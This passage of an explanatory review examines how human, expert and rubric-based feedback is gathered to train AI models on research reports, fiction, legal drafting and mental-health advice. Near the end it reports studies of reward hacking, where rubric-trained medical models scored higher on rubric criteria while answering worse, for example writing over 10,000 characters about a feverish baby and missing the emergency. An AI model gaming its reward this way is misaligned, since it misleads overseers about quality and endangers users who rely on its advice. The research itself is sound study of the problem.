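| GPT-5 writing a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| Rubric writer trained on the comparisons | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than chance. The researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question, so the rubric probably measured qualities that both reports had.

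The practical upper limit for any such method is probably higher than 71.4%, the rate of agreement between raters. Lv and colleagues treat that rate as the limit, which would leave little room for improvement. But the test labels are majority votes of three people, and a majority is easier to predict than one person's choice. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

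The learned rubrics also worked as a training reward. One research system scored 49.3 on a benchmark for research reports after training with them, compared with 42.9 after training with the general rubric. Language models grade that benchmark's reports for comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well they follow instructions, so a report could do well on all four and still contain false statements.

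The comparisons contain little information about factual errors. Human reviewers and a language model had removed reports with evident errors before the raters saw them, and the raters considered qualities such as usefulness, coherence and completeness. In training, the model that scored each criterion was given the question and the report but not the report's sources, so even if a rubric included accuracy, the model could only judge whether the report seemed accurate.

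### How citations affect the choice

Citations are supposed to solve this problem by letting readers check a claim. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined how citations relate to people's choices between two answers to a scientific question. The study used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, judged by 102 researchers, and 169 from ResearchQA, which had 31 PhD-level raters.

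Hou and colleagues fitted a statistical model, related to the Bradley-Terry formula, that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. One feature was the diversity of the sources, measured as entropy. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0, while one that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. They also had four language models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when a feature increased by one standard deviation.

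| Feature of the answer | Researchers, SciArena | PhD-level raters, ResearchQA | Four language models, SciArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse sources | +1.8 | +11.7 | +5.2 to +7.5 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 | −12.8 to +1.4 |
| More mismatches between text and reference list | not measured | −10.1 | not measured |
| Greater length | −1.2 (could be chance) | +21.4 | 0.0 to +11.1 |

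People in both groups favoured answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall. The preference for varied sources is barely distinguishable from zero in SciArena, and the ResearchQA figures come from a small sample with only two models writing the answers. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the citations caused the choices.

Raters had good reason to penalise mismatches, because a citation missing from the reference list may be invented. But a rater can notice a mismatch without opening any of the sources, and none of these features measures whether the cited paper supports the claim. An answer that cites six real papers and misdescribes one would look the same in this analysis as an answer that describes all six correctly.

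The raters in both datasets could look at the cited sources. Hou and colleagues say that even experts sometimes judge citations lazily or by rules of thumb, though they did not measure how often raters opened a source. If raters rarely do, a reward model will learn to favor answers that look well cited, whether or not their citations are sound.

Language models used as judges were also swayed by appearances. Hou and colleagues altered the reference lists of ResearchQA answers but not the answers themselves. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles reduced the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the web links so that titles led to the wrong papers reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, although a person who clicked on the links could have spotted the problem.

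Hou and colleagues suggest giving raters clear criteria for citations, or tools that display the key passages of each source. Displaying these passages would probably help in the same way as the model-written criticisms of summaries, by pointing raters to something they can judge. But if the source is a specialised paper, raters also have to understand the passage, which may take expertise in the field.

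## Creative writing: what lay readers and trained writers prefer

Raters can't check a story against a source, as they can with a summary, and ten good stories written from one prompt may share no characters, events or sentences. Researchers therefore often use fiction as an example of a task with no right answer.

Reader ratings seem a natural training signal for fiction, which exists largely to please its readers. Approval of a summary is only a proxy for its accuracy, but a reader who says that a story moved her can hardly be mistaken. Even language models seem better at picking out a good story than at writing one. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had small models write several stories from the same prompt, compare them in pairs and pick the best. A stronger model picked that story over a single attempt more than half the time, and did so more often when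 there were more stories to choose from.

But readers don't all like the same stories, so a developer who collects ratings has to decide whose to collect.

### Lay and trained readers on the same pages

Porter and Machery reported in 2024 that non-expert readers often preferred AI-generated poems to those of canonical poets, including Shakespeare. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) contrast this finding with studies in which literary critics consistently chose human stories over AI ones. The poetry and story studies differed in both their texts and their readers, so they can't show which difference mattered.

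Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave lay readers and trained writers the same pairs of passages. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from graduate (Master of Fine Arts) programmes, to imitate 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer worked from a brief with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of the new passage's content. The researchers gave the same briefs to three 2024 language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). In a second condition, they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

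The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which, and nobody judged their own work. They chose which passage was better written and which was closer to the author's style. For the style question, the readers also saw the author's original.

| How the AI passage was made | Question | Trained readers who chose the AI passage | General readers who chose the AI passage |
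|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with the brief | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| Prompting with the brief | Closer in style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on the author's works | Better written | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning on the author's works | Closer in style | 74% | 80% |

The fine-tuning percentages are the study's own estimates, and the prompting percentages follow from its odds ratios. Trained readers chose human prose between two and a half and three times as often as prompted AI prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this preference as six- to eight-fold, but their figure divides the odds of choosing one text by the odds of choosing the other, which gives the square of the ratio between how often each was chosen.

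The gap is still large enough to reverse a training signal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the prompted AI prose scores about 1 point below the human prose on quality when trained readers choose, and 0.3 points above it when general readers choose. A developer who used the general readers' ratings would train the model to write more in the style that trained readers disliked.

The general readers' preference was weak, and they often disagreed with one another. Their inter-rater reliability on the quality of prompted passages was 0.08, barely above chance, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. But with 19 general readers per pair, their average preference for AI writing was clear, and a reward model trained on their judgments would learn that average.

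*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same experiment with 131 lay readers. When a human passage was paired with one from prompted AI, the majority of trained readers chose the human passage in 83% of pairs, and the majority of lay readers did so in 44%. The passages and the 28 trained readers were the same, so this is not an independent replication. After the AI was fine-tuned, the remaining difference between the two groups could have been due to chance with 131 lay readers, but not with 516.

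Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. People who take a newspaper quiz are not a random sample, but the result lends some support to the experiment, where the figure for general readers was 57%.

The reversal after fine-tuning rests on narrower evidence. The researchers generated one passage for each of the 30 authors and paired it with three human imitations, so the trained readers' preference for AI prose is based on only 30 short AI passages. The human writers were also imitating somebody else, and the result doesn't show whether they would have lost when writing in their own voices or over the length of a whole story.

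### Missed faults or a different taste

Trained readers may notice faults in fiction that lay readers miss. If so, lay ratings contain a shared error, and a developer should pay for trained raters. Alternatively, trained readers may have different tastes, in which case a model trained on their ratings would write stories that most people like less.

The question about style gives the best evidence of readers' skill, because they could compare both imitations with the original and didn't have to like the author to say which was closer. With prompted passages, reliability on this question was 0.58 for trained readers and 0.10 for general readers. The general readers split almost evenly between the human and AI imitations, as they would if they couldn't tell which was closer.

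Trained readers also seem to have reacted to particular features of the AI prose. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers chose prompted passages less often as the detector's score for machine authorship rose, while general readers hardly penalised high-scoring passages. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between this score and trained readers' choices. After fine-tuning, this contribution was too small to distinguish from zero.

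That 16% leaves most of the trained readers' objection unexplained, and adding two other measured features of style raised the share explained to only about 25%. Fine-tuning also raised the general readers' preference for AI prose from 57% to 70%, so they did respond to whatever it changed, though perhaps without being able to say what had improved.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that experts' written reasons often singled out the same flaw or image in a passage independently. For example, two experts objected to the same over-explaining in an imitation of Annie Ernaux. Such agreement is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from shared schooling. The experts were all 25 to 35 years old and living in the United States, and nearly all had attended similar programmes, which have taught generations of writers maxims such as "Show, don't tell".

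Lay readers praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow more often than experts did. In one pair of passages, an expert admired one for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang, while a lay reader had to reread it and preferred the other for its simple language. Both noticed the unusual voice but disagreed about whether it was worth the effort. More expertise might have changed the lay reader's mind.

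More generally, readers seem to find AI text easier to read than human text. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants found the human text more readable in only about 30% of pairs. They also tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Readability can also sway trained writers. After Chakrabarty and Dhillon told the writers which passages were AI-generated, one admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability", though by then the writer had a reason to look for an excuse.

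Marco and colleagues make the fullest case that lay and expert readers differ in taste. They combined five collections of judgements, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a model to predict choices from 17 measurable features of a text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and swings of emotion. They then grouped the readers by which features best predicted their choices. The two resulting groups largely matched lay and expert readers, even though the method had no information about anyone's expertise. Complex sentences, a varied vocabulary and readability mattered most for the mainly lay group, while range of themes, sentence rhythm and variation in feeling mattered more for the mainly expert group. Literature students fell into both groups.

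Lay and expert readers judged different stories, which weakens this analysis. In one collection, business students compared film synopses by a small language model with those of average writers, and favoured the AI text in 58% of comparisons. In another, critics and professional writers compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*, and favoured the AI text in 2%. A feature can predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the stories the reader saw, so some of the difference between the groups may come from differences between the collections.

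Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing one feature of a passage at a time. For example, they could replace only the clichés and show both versions to both groups, then point out the clichés to lay readers who had preferred the original. Readers who changed their minds would have missed a fault, much as the raters of summaries did before they saw a model's criticisms. Readers who still didn't mind the clichés would have a different taste. Marco and colleagues say that only experiments of this kind could show what causes the preferences.

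Another useful test would be to have lay readers read twenty stories by the same model. If they came to dislike its style, that would suggest that the experts' objection comes more from having read more than from taste. On present evidence, trained readers seem to be skilled at judging style, but their verdicts on quality probably also reflect preferences that other readers need not share.

### Why single comparisons don't penalise sameness

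Readers see a cliché as a fault only if they have seen it before. The same is true of plots and heroines' names that a model uses often, and someone who reads only one of its stories can't know that they are repeated.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, found that generative AI makes individual pieces of writing more creative but less diverse as a group. Some evidence also suggests that training on preferences makes prose less original. Marco and colleagues report other researchers' finding that such training lowered language models' scores by about 30% on a "Creativity Index", which measures how far a text departs from phrases already on the web.

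Chakrabarty's experiment could not have detected a preference for certain plots, because the brief specified what happened in each passage and every author required a different style.

The usual method of training gives a model no reason to vary its stories. The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt x and a single output y, while variety is a property of many outputs taken together. If the model could ignore the penalty for drifting from its starting point, it would earn most by producing its highest-scoring story every time. With the penalty, the ideal policy gives each output a probability proportional to

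π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model begins half its stories at a funeral, and readers prefer those stories 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores them 0.41 points higher. Training raises the share of funeral openings from 50% to 60% if β is 1, and to 98% if β is 0.1. A mild preference can make the opening nearly universal, even though no reader made a mistake or asked for a funeral every time, because each comparison counts in favour of the same opening.

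Adding raters would only make the 60% figure more precise. If raters had grown tired of funerals, new rounds of ratings might help by lowering the reward for them, but the model could then switch to the next most popular opening. Experts who have read a great deal of AI prose probably penalise its habits even when they see only one passage, because they compare it with others they remember. To penalise sameness directly, developers would have to judge outputs together, for instance by asking raters to choose between two sets of ten stories, or by reducing a story's reward when it resembles others from the same prompt.

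### Learning a reward from published writing

Expert ratings of prose are expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained readers $75 for ten judgements of quality, each with a written explanation. At that price, the 65,000 comparisons that OpenAI used for its summaries would cost nearly $490,000.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, avoid this cost by using texts that experts have already written. They argue that a reward model trained on non-experts' rankings cannot certify expert writing, and they found that replacing the raters with language models did not solve the problem. In one test, a model wrote a missing section of a high-quality research paper, and a model judge compared it with the original. The judge preferred the model's version in 64% to 85% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judge scored both versions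 against a model-written rubric, the model's version won every time.

Li and colleagues therefore train the rubrics before they train the writing model. They start with an instruction that tells a language model how to write a rubric for a given text. They use the resulting rubrics to score both the expert's original and a machine-written version. Another model then uses the cases where the machine-written version scored too high to revise the instruction, aiming to widen the expert's lead. After several revisions, the researchers use the rubrics as the reward for the writing model. They can then repeat the process with the improved writing model until the rubrics no longer score the expert's text higher.

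The first rubrics for papers were long content checklists, which rewarded a section for cramming in material from the whole paper. Later rubrics rewarded sections for being selective and concise. On papers kept out of the rubric training, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human-written sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for machine-written ones.

A rubric trained in this way might detect human authorship instead of measuring quality. Li and colleagues told the revising model to avoid superficial giveaways, and they tested the rubrics on papers of different quality. The best-written human papers scored 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's versions, and the worst only 0.37 points above. The rubrics therefore seem to measure quality at least in part.

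For fiction, the researchers had a model continue stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, starting in the middle of a scene. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on 2,290 such examples. Its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the original authors score 10. The best of the larger commercial models scored 6.8, but it had not trained on these rubrics.

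Only the researchers themselves judged the result. In a blind comparison, they preferred the trained model's continuation to the starting model's by 19 to 1. The margin is wide, but the sample is tiny and the starting model was weak, tending to produce similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". The researchers did not report a blind comparison with the original authors' own continuations.

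Measurements of the prose also showed a change that the rubric did not detect. Li and colleagues tried adding a second reward, computed by a program, for matching surface features of the human original.

| Story continuations | Original authors | Starting model | Trained on the rubric | Trained on the rubric and surface features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length, in words | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
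| Number of paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubric alone took the model's sentences from too short to far too long. The second reward corrected much of this without changing the rubric score, so the score evidently did not reflect a drift that a program could measure. Because the program compares each story with its own human original, it can also move the model towards the variety found in human writing, but only in the features it has been written to count.

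### Adding criteria one at a time

Motwani and colleagues rely on the starting model's ability to distinguish better stories from worse ones, instead of on expert ratings or expert texts. For each prompt, the model under training writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the starting model compares them in pairs on one criterion, such as plot coherence. A story that beats five of the other seven scores 5/7 on that criterion.

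Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria, each of the older four carries an eighth. The researchers chose 100 steps because models trained on one criterion alone overoptimised for it. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

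On one fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the full method beat the starting model, Qwen3-4B, 73.9% of the time. Training on scores from a fixed rubric achieved 57.5%. Training on comparisons but presenting all the criteria from the start achieved 69.6%, so most of the improvement came from replacing scores with comparisons.

Three professional annotators each judged 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, well above the about 38% expected if each had chosen independently at that rate. Their agreement suggests a real improvement over a small starting model. However, the study does not describe the annotators as writers or critics, and Chakrabarty's results show that different readers can have opposite preferences.

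The method also kept the model's word choices more varied, as measured by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. At the end of training, entropy was 93% of its initial level. With the fixed rubric, it fell to 73%, and the stories became repetitive and occasionally included stray foreign words. But a model can vary its wording and still reuse the same plot. The annotators compared stories in pairs, so they had little chance of noticing repeated plots.

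## Legal drafting: comparisons against scoring by checklist

A lawyer files a brief to persuade a court, and the court then rules for one side. That ruling seems to provide a fixed score for the brief, which fiction lacks because readers can like different stories without anyone being mistaken.

Whether a brief wins its case would be a poor training signal. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out in *JudgmentBench* (2026) that a strong brief can lose because the facts or the judge's preferences are against it, and a weak one can win because the law clearly favours its side. Suppose the facts and the law settle nine cases in ten whatever the lawyers write, and the better brief wins the tenth. If good briefs are equally common on both sides, the better brief wins only 55% of the time (half of 90%, plus 10%). A developer would need a great many cases to detect that difference, and a lawsuit can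 take years.

If the clients with the strongest cases also hire the most expensive lawyers, a model trained on outcomes would learn those lawyers' habits, whether or not the habits persuade anyone. Training on more cases would not fix this. Many legal documents, such as contract clauses, also never reach a court.

That leaves lawyers' opinions, which developers can collect as comparisons or as rubric scores. Yang and colleagues collected both from the same pool of lawyers on the same tasks.

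### Building documents of known quality

To find out whether lawyers' comparisons or rubric scores work better, researchers need a standard of quality that doesn't depend on either. If they treated the comparisons as the truth, comparisons would win by definition, and the same is true of rubric scores.

Even when the average of several raters' grades is reliable, it can measure the wrong thing. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grade and 0.96 for the average of all 17. But Nagl also cites evidence that grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon.

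Yang and colleagues therefore created the differences in quality themselves. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private test set owned by the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to make an indemnity clause more favourable to the client, and another is to draft counterarguments to the other side's brief. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three levels, called excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts differed only in the level they requested for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The researchers generated 50 versions at each level so that the result would not depend on any single document.

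The 51 lawyers recruited had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data-labelling company. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either compared the three possible pairs or scored each document against Harvey's rubric. The lawyers switched method from one task to the next. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, which have 2 to 26 criteria and deduct points for faults such as invented material.

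### How well each method recovered the intended order

The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate: how often one lawyer's judgement favoured the higher-level document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where pooled judgements put "excellent" above "intermediate" | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
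| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the three levels came out in the intended order, and −1 means they came out in reverse order. Swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5.

The correlation for comparisons looks much stronger than the win rate because pooling magnifies a modest individual advantage, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each is right 67% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons actually put 82 of the 90 pairs of levels (91%) in the intended order.

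Pooled rubric scores did so for only 51 of the 90, little better than chance. Adding more lawyers would not necessarily improve this, because any fault in the criteria would affect all their scores.

Checklist scoring seems to have gone wrong because individual criteria usually failed to separate excellent documents from intermediate ones. When Yang and colleagues compared the two on one criterion at a time, 75.4% of the comparisons were ties. The excellent document got more points in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. For example, if a rubric gives a point for finding the clause that applies when a company changes hands, two memos that find it get the same point, even if only one explains what the client should do about it. The total scores varied widely, so the rubrics were not simply too easy.

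All eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested on both tasks also had a higher win rate with comparisons than with rubrics. GPT-5.4's win rate was 59.9% with comparisons and 42.7% with rubrics, while Claude Opus 4.8's was 89.0% and 46.5%. Another Claude model had written the documents, which may have made the levels easier for Claude Opus 4.8 to recognise.

GPT-5.4 did worse than chance with rubrics because it took more points off the better documents. On average, it gave intermediate documents 9.4 points and deducted 1.9, and gave excellent ones 10.3 and deducted 3.0, so the excellent documents had the lower total. When the researchers ignored deductions, the share of tasks on which it scored the excellent document above the intermediate one rose from 37% to 83%. The same change barely improved lawyers' rubric scoring.

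### Why comparing may be easier than scoring

Yang and colleagues trace one explanation to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. One problem with scores is that raters use different scales. Suppose a strict lawyer would give two memos 4 and 5, while a generous one would give them 7 and 8. Both think the second memo is better. But if the generous lawyer scores only the first memo and the strict lawyer only the second, the first wins by 7 to 5. Comparisons avoid this because a rater's strictness affects both memos equally.

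Graders can disagree widely about legal work. Nagl reports that when 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 German law practice exams, the highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

But strictness cannot explain the result in *JudgmentBench*. Each lawyer who used a rubric scored all three levels on that task, so a strict lawyer marked all of them down. Thurstone's argument could still apply in a narrower form if lawyers judge small differences more consistently with both documents in front of them.

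The other explanation is that experts recognise qualities they cannot list in advance, such as persuasive force or good strategy, so their rubrics leave these out. In five of the rubrics, 80% of the criteria corresponded to the six qualities in the prompt, but most of those criteria were about completeness. A document could therefore earn most of its points by mentioning the right things.

Comparisons helped the most experienced lawyers least, though they should have helped them most if unspoken expertise were the main reason. Lawyers with up to seven years' experience had a win rate of about 74% when comparing, while those with at least 20 years had 56%, against 51% with rubrics. Only seven lawyers were in the most experienced group, so the drop may not hold up in a larger sample. They may also have read less carefully, or disagreed with the prompt's description of excellence, as a senior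 partner might who prefers a shorter memo.

### How much of the result comes from length

The excellent documents were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. A program that picked the longer document would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did, so a high win rate is weak evidence of legal judgement.

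Yang and colleagues tested this by bringing back 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons. They kept the excellent document in each pair but replaced the lower-level one with a new, longer version. The lawyers' preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The researchers separated the effect of length, L, from everything else, Q, by assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it:

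0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. At equal length, lawyers would then choose the excellent document 57% of the time, and about two thirds of their original preference for it was associated with its length. The 95% confidence interval for Q is wide, from 0.007 to 0.132.

Some of that extra length may have made the new versions better, since a longer memo can cover an exception that matters to the client. But the gaps in word count imply that a typical document ran to well over a thousand words, so lawyers who spent about two minutes on a comparison were probably skimming.

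Nobody repeated the length test with rubrics, so the advantage of comparisons over rubrics at equal length is unknown. The estimate of 57% is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of documents.

The design has other weaknesses. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, while a real draft may be thorough but unclear. When the researchers mixed the levels, GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons than with checklist scoring, by 58% to 45%, but no lawyers judged those documents. The study also tested only the rubrics that Harvey supplied, and better ones might close much of the gap.

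One of the researchers works for Harvey and another for Snorkel AI, and both companies have a commercial interest in how legal AI is evaluated. The result does not obviously favor Harvey, whose rubrics did badly. The researchers have published the documents and ratings, so others can test different rubrics on them.

### Models trained on rubric rewards

Yang and colleagues did not train a model on either kind of rating. Two studies that did train models found that rubrics made a better reward than the alternatives tested.

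In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical questions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each answer, either with or without a rubric for that question. The researchers tested the trained models on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
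|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Judge's score guided by a model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Judge's score guided by a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge's score guided by a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The judge in the last three rows read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better than marking each criterion and adding up the points, as the lawyers had to do. A rubric may therefore be more useful for guiding an overall judgement than for adding up points.

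HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it may favour models trained on rubrics. But rubric training also improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% relative to training on the judge's unaided score.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares checklists with preference rewards more directly. The researchers had a model write a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. For a request to translate a sentence into Spanish, one item is whether the text is in Spanish and another is whether the translation is accurate and complete. A larger model scored pairs of responses on each item, helped by small programs for items that code could check exactly. The response with the higher weighted average was treated as preferred, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct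 on these pairs by direct preference optimisation.

They also trained the model on pairs ranked by two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and on pairs ranked by the same larger model without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Same judge, no checklist | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, whole prompts) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
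| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Checklists did best on the first three benchmarks, which test whether a model follows detailed instructions. Skywork did best on the other two, which use more general requests, and its lead on AlpacaEval was large. The cleanest evidence for checklists is that they beat the same judge working without them, since the judge's ability was the same in both cases. The comparison with the reward models is less clean, because they were smaller than the judge and neither was trained on comparisons of these responses.

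### Whether the findings conflict

The legal and training results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Gunjal and colleagues showed that a rubric improves on unaided scoring, the kind of judgement Thurstone thought people were bad at. They did not test a reward learned from comparisons. Viswanathan and colleagues did, but their requests often had explicit requirements, so a checklist can cover most of what matters. But most of the requirements for a persuasive brief are not stated in the request.

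A reward can rank outputs well and still be less useful in training. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward scores the preferred response higher, the Skywork reward model got 89.9% on difficult chat questions and the checklists got 80.7%. Yet training with the checklists produced the better model on all three instruction-following benchmarks. So even if rewards based on comparisons rank legal documents better than rubrics do, training with them won't necessarily produce a better legal model.

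Rubrics can also do more harm in training than their ranking errors suggest, because the model learns which points are easy to earn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, with a judge marking each criterion separately and the marks added up. The model's score on detailed medical criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria from physicians, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

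Summing the points let an answer make up for missing an emergency by giving minor advice. When the researchers grouped related criteria and gave points only when an answer met every criterion in a group and avoided a specified failure, the second score recovered to 36.8, still well below its starting value. An AI model did all this scoring. The damage also depended on the task, and in creative writing, judges who saw no rubric strongly preferred the trained model.

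*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar split on medical questions. AI judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise. Harvey's rubrics also lean towards completeness, so a legal model trained on them might change in the same way. Training on the lawyers' comparisons might also lengthen the model's documents, since the lawyers tended to choose the longer document.

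People can inspect and challenge a rubric, an advantage that a ranking test does not measure. Nagl argues that rubrics should remain the default for law exams, where students need reasons for their grades. But German examination law forbids marking a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong, and Nagl found no study that had tested automatic graders on defensible solutions that differ from the expected one. A model trained on a rubric with one expected solution would learn to avoid these alternatives. A shared rubric also does not guarantee that graders will agree, as psychiatrists' ratings of mental-health advice show.

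Some developers of legal reward models now combine comparisons with checklists. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model judge legal answers using rubrics, and people then verified the resulting preferences. *LexReward* (2026) describes turning a list of legal qualities into both rubrics and preference data. If these rubrics omit the same qualities as Harvey's did, the preferences built from them will omit them too, unless the people checking them notice the gap. Learning the criteria from lawyers' comparisons, as Lv and colleagues did with research reports, would at least start from judgements made without a checklist.

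A direct test would train one legal model on comparisons and another on rubrics, then have other lawyers compare documents of similar length from the two models. The existing 1,530 comparisons are few for such training. Collecting 65,000, as OpenAI did for summaries, would take about 2,080 hours at the lawyers' median pace. At the rates Yang and colleagues used to value lawyers' time, those hours would cost $260,000 with lawyers from Snorkel AI and about $2.1 million with lawyers from the large firms.

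## Mental-health advice: qualified experts who disagree

Mental-health advice has no quick test of success either. A chatbot's reply has helped if the person finds care and recovers, but that can take years, and the developer rarely learns the outcome. Developers therefore ask clinicians to judge the replies.

Pooling the lawyers' comparisons worked because most lawyers leaned towards the same document. The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) often disagreed, even about what was dangerous, despite their shared medical training and the fact that a bad reply to a suicidal person can contribute to a death.

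### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user says he is drinking more, while another mentions only that his after-work routine has become more "elaborate". GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message.

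The psychiatrists had between 4 and 13 years of clinical experience. They spent 90 minutes together discussing the rating scales and practising on examples. Each then rated all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had written them. They scored each reply on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using a rubric that described every point on every scale.

Jafari and colleagues measured inter-rater reliability mainly with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random error. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

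| Factor | ICC | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
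| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Reliability was poor on all eight factors. It was worst on boundaries, which covers whether a reply makes clear what an AI cannot do and when to see a professional. On that factor, Rater A's average was 1.69 points higher than Rater C's.

A second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203 for boundaries. Alpha compares how much raters disagree about the same reply with how much they would disagree if all the ratings were shuffled. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one rater scored a reply high, the others scored it low.

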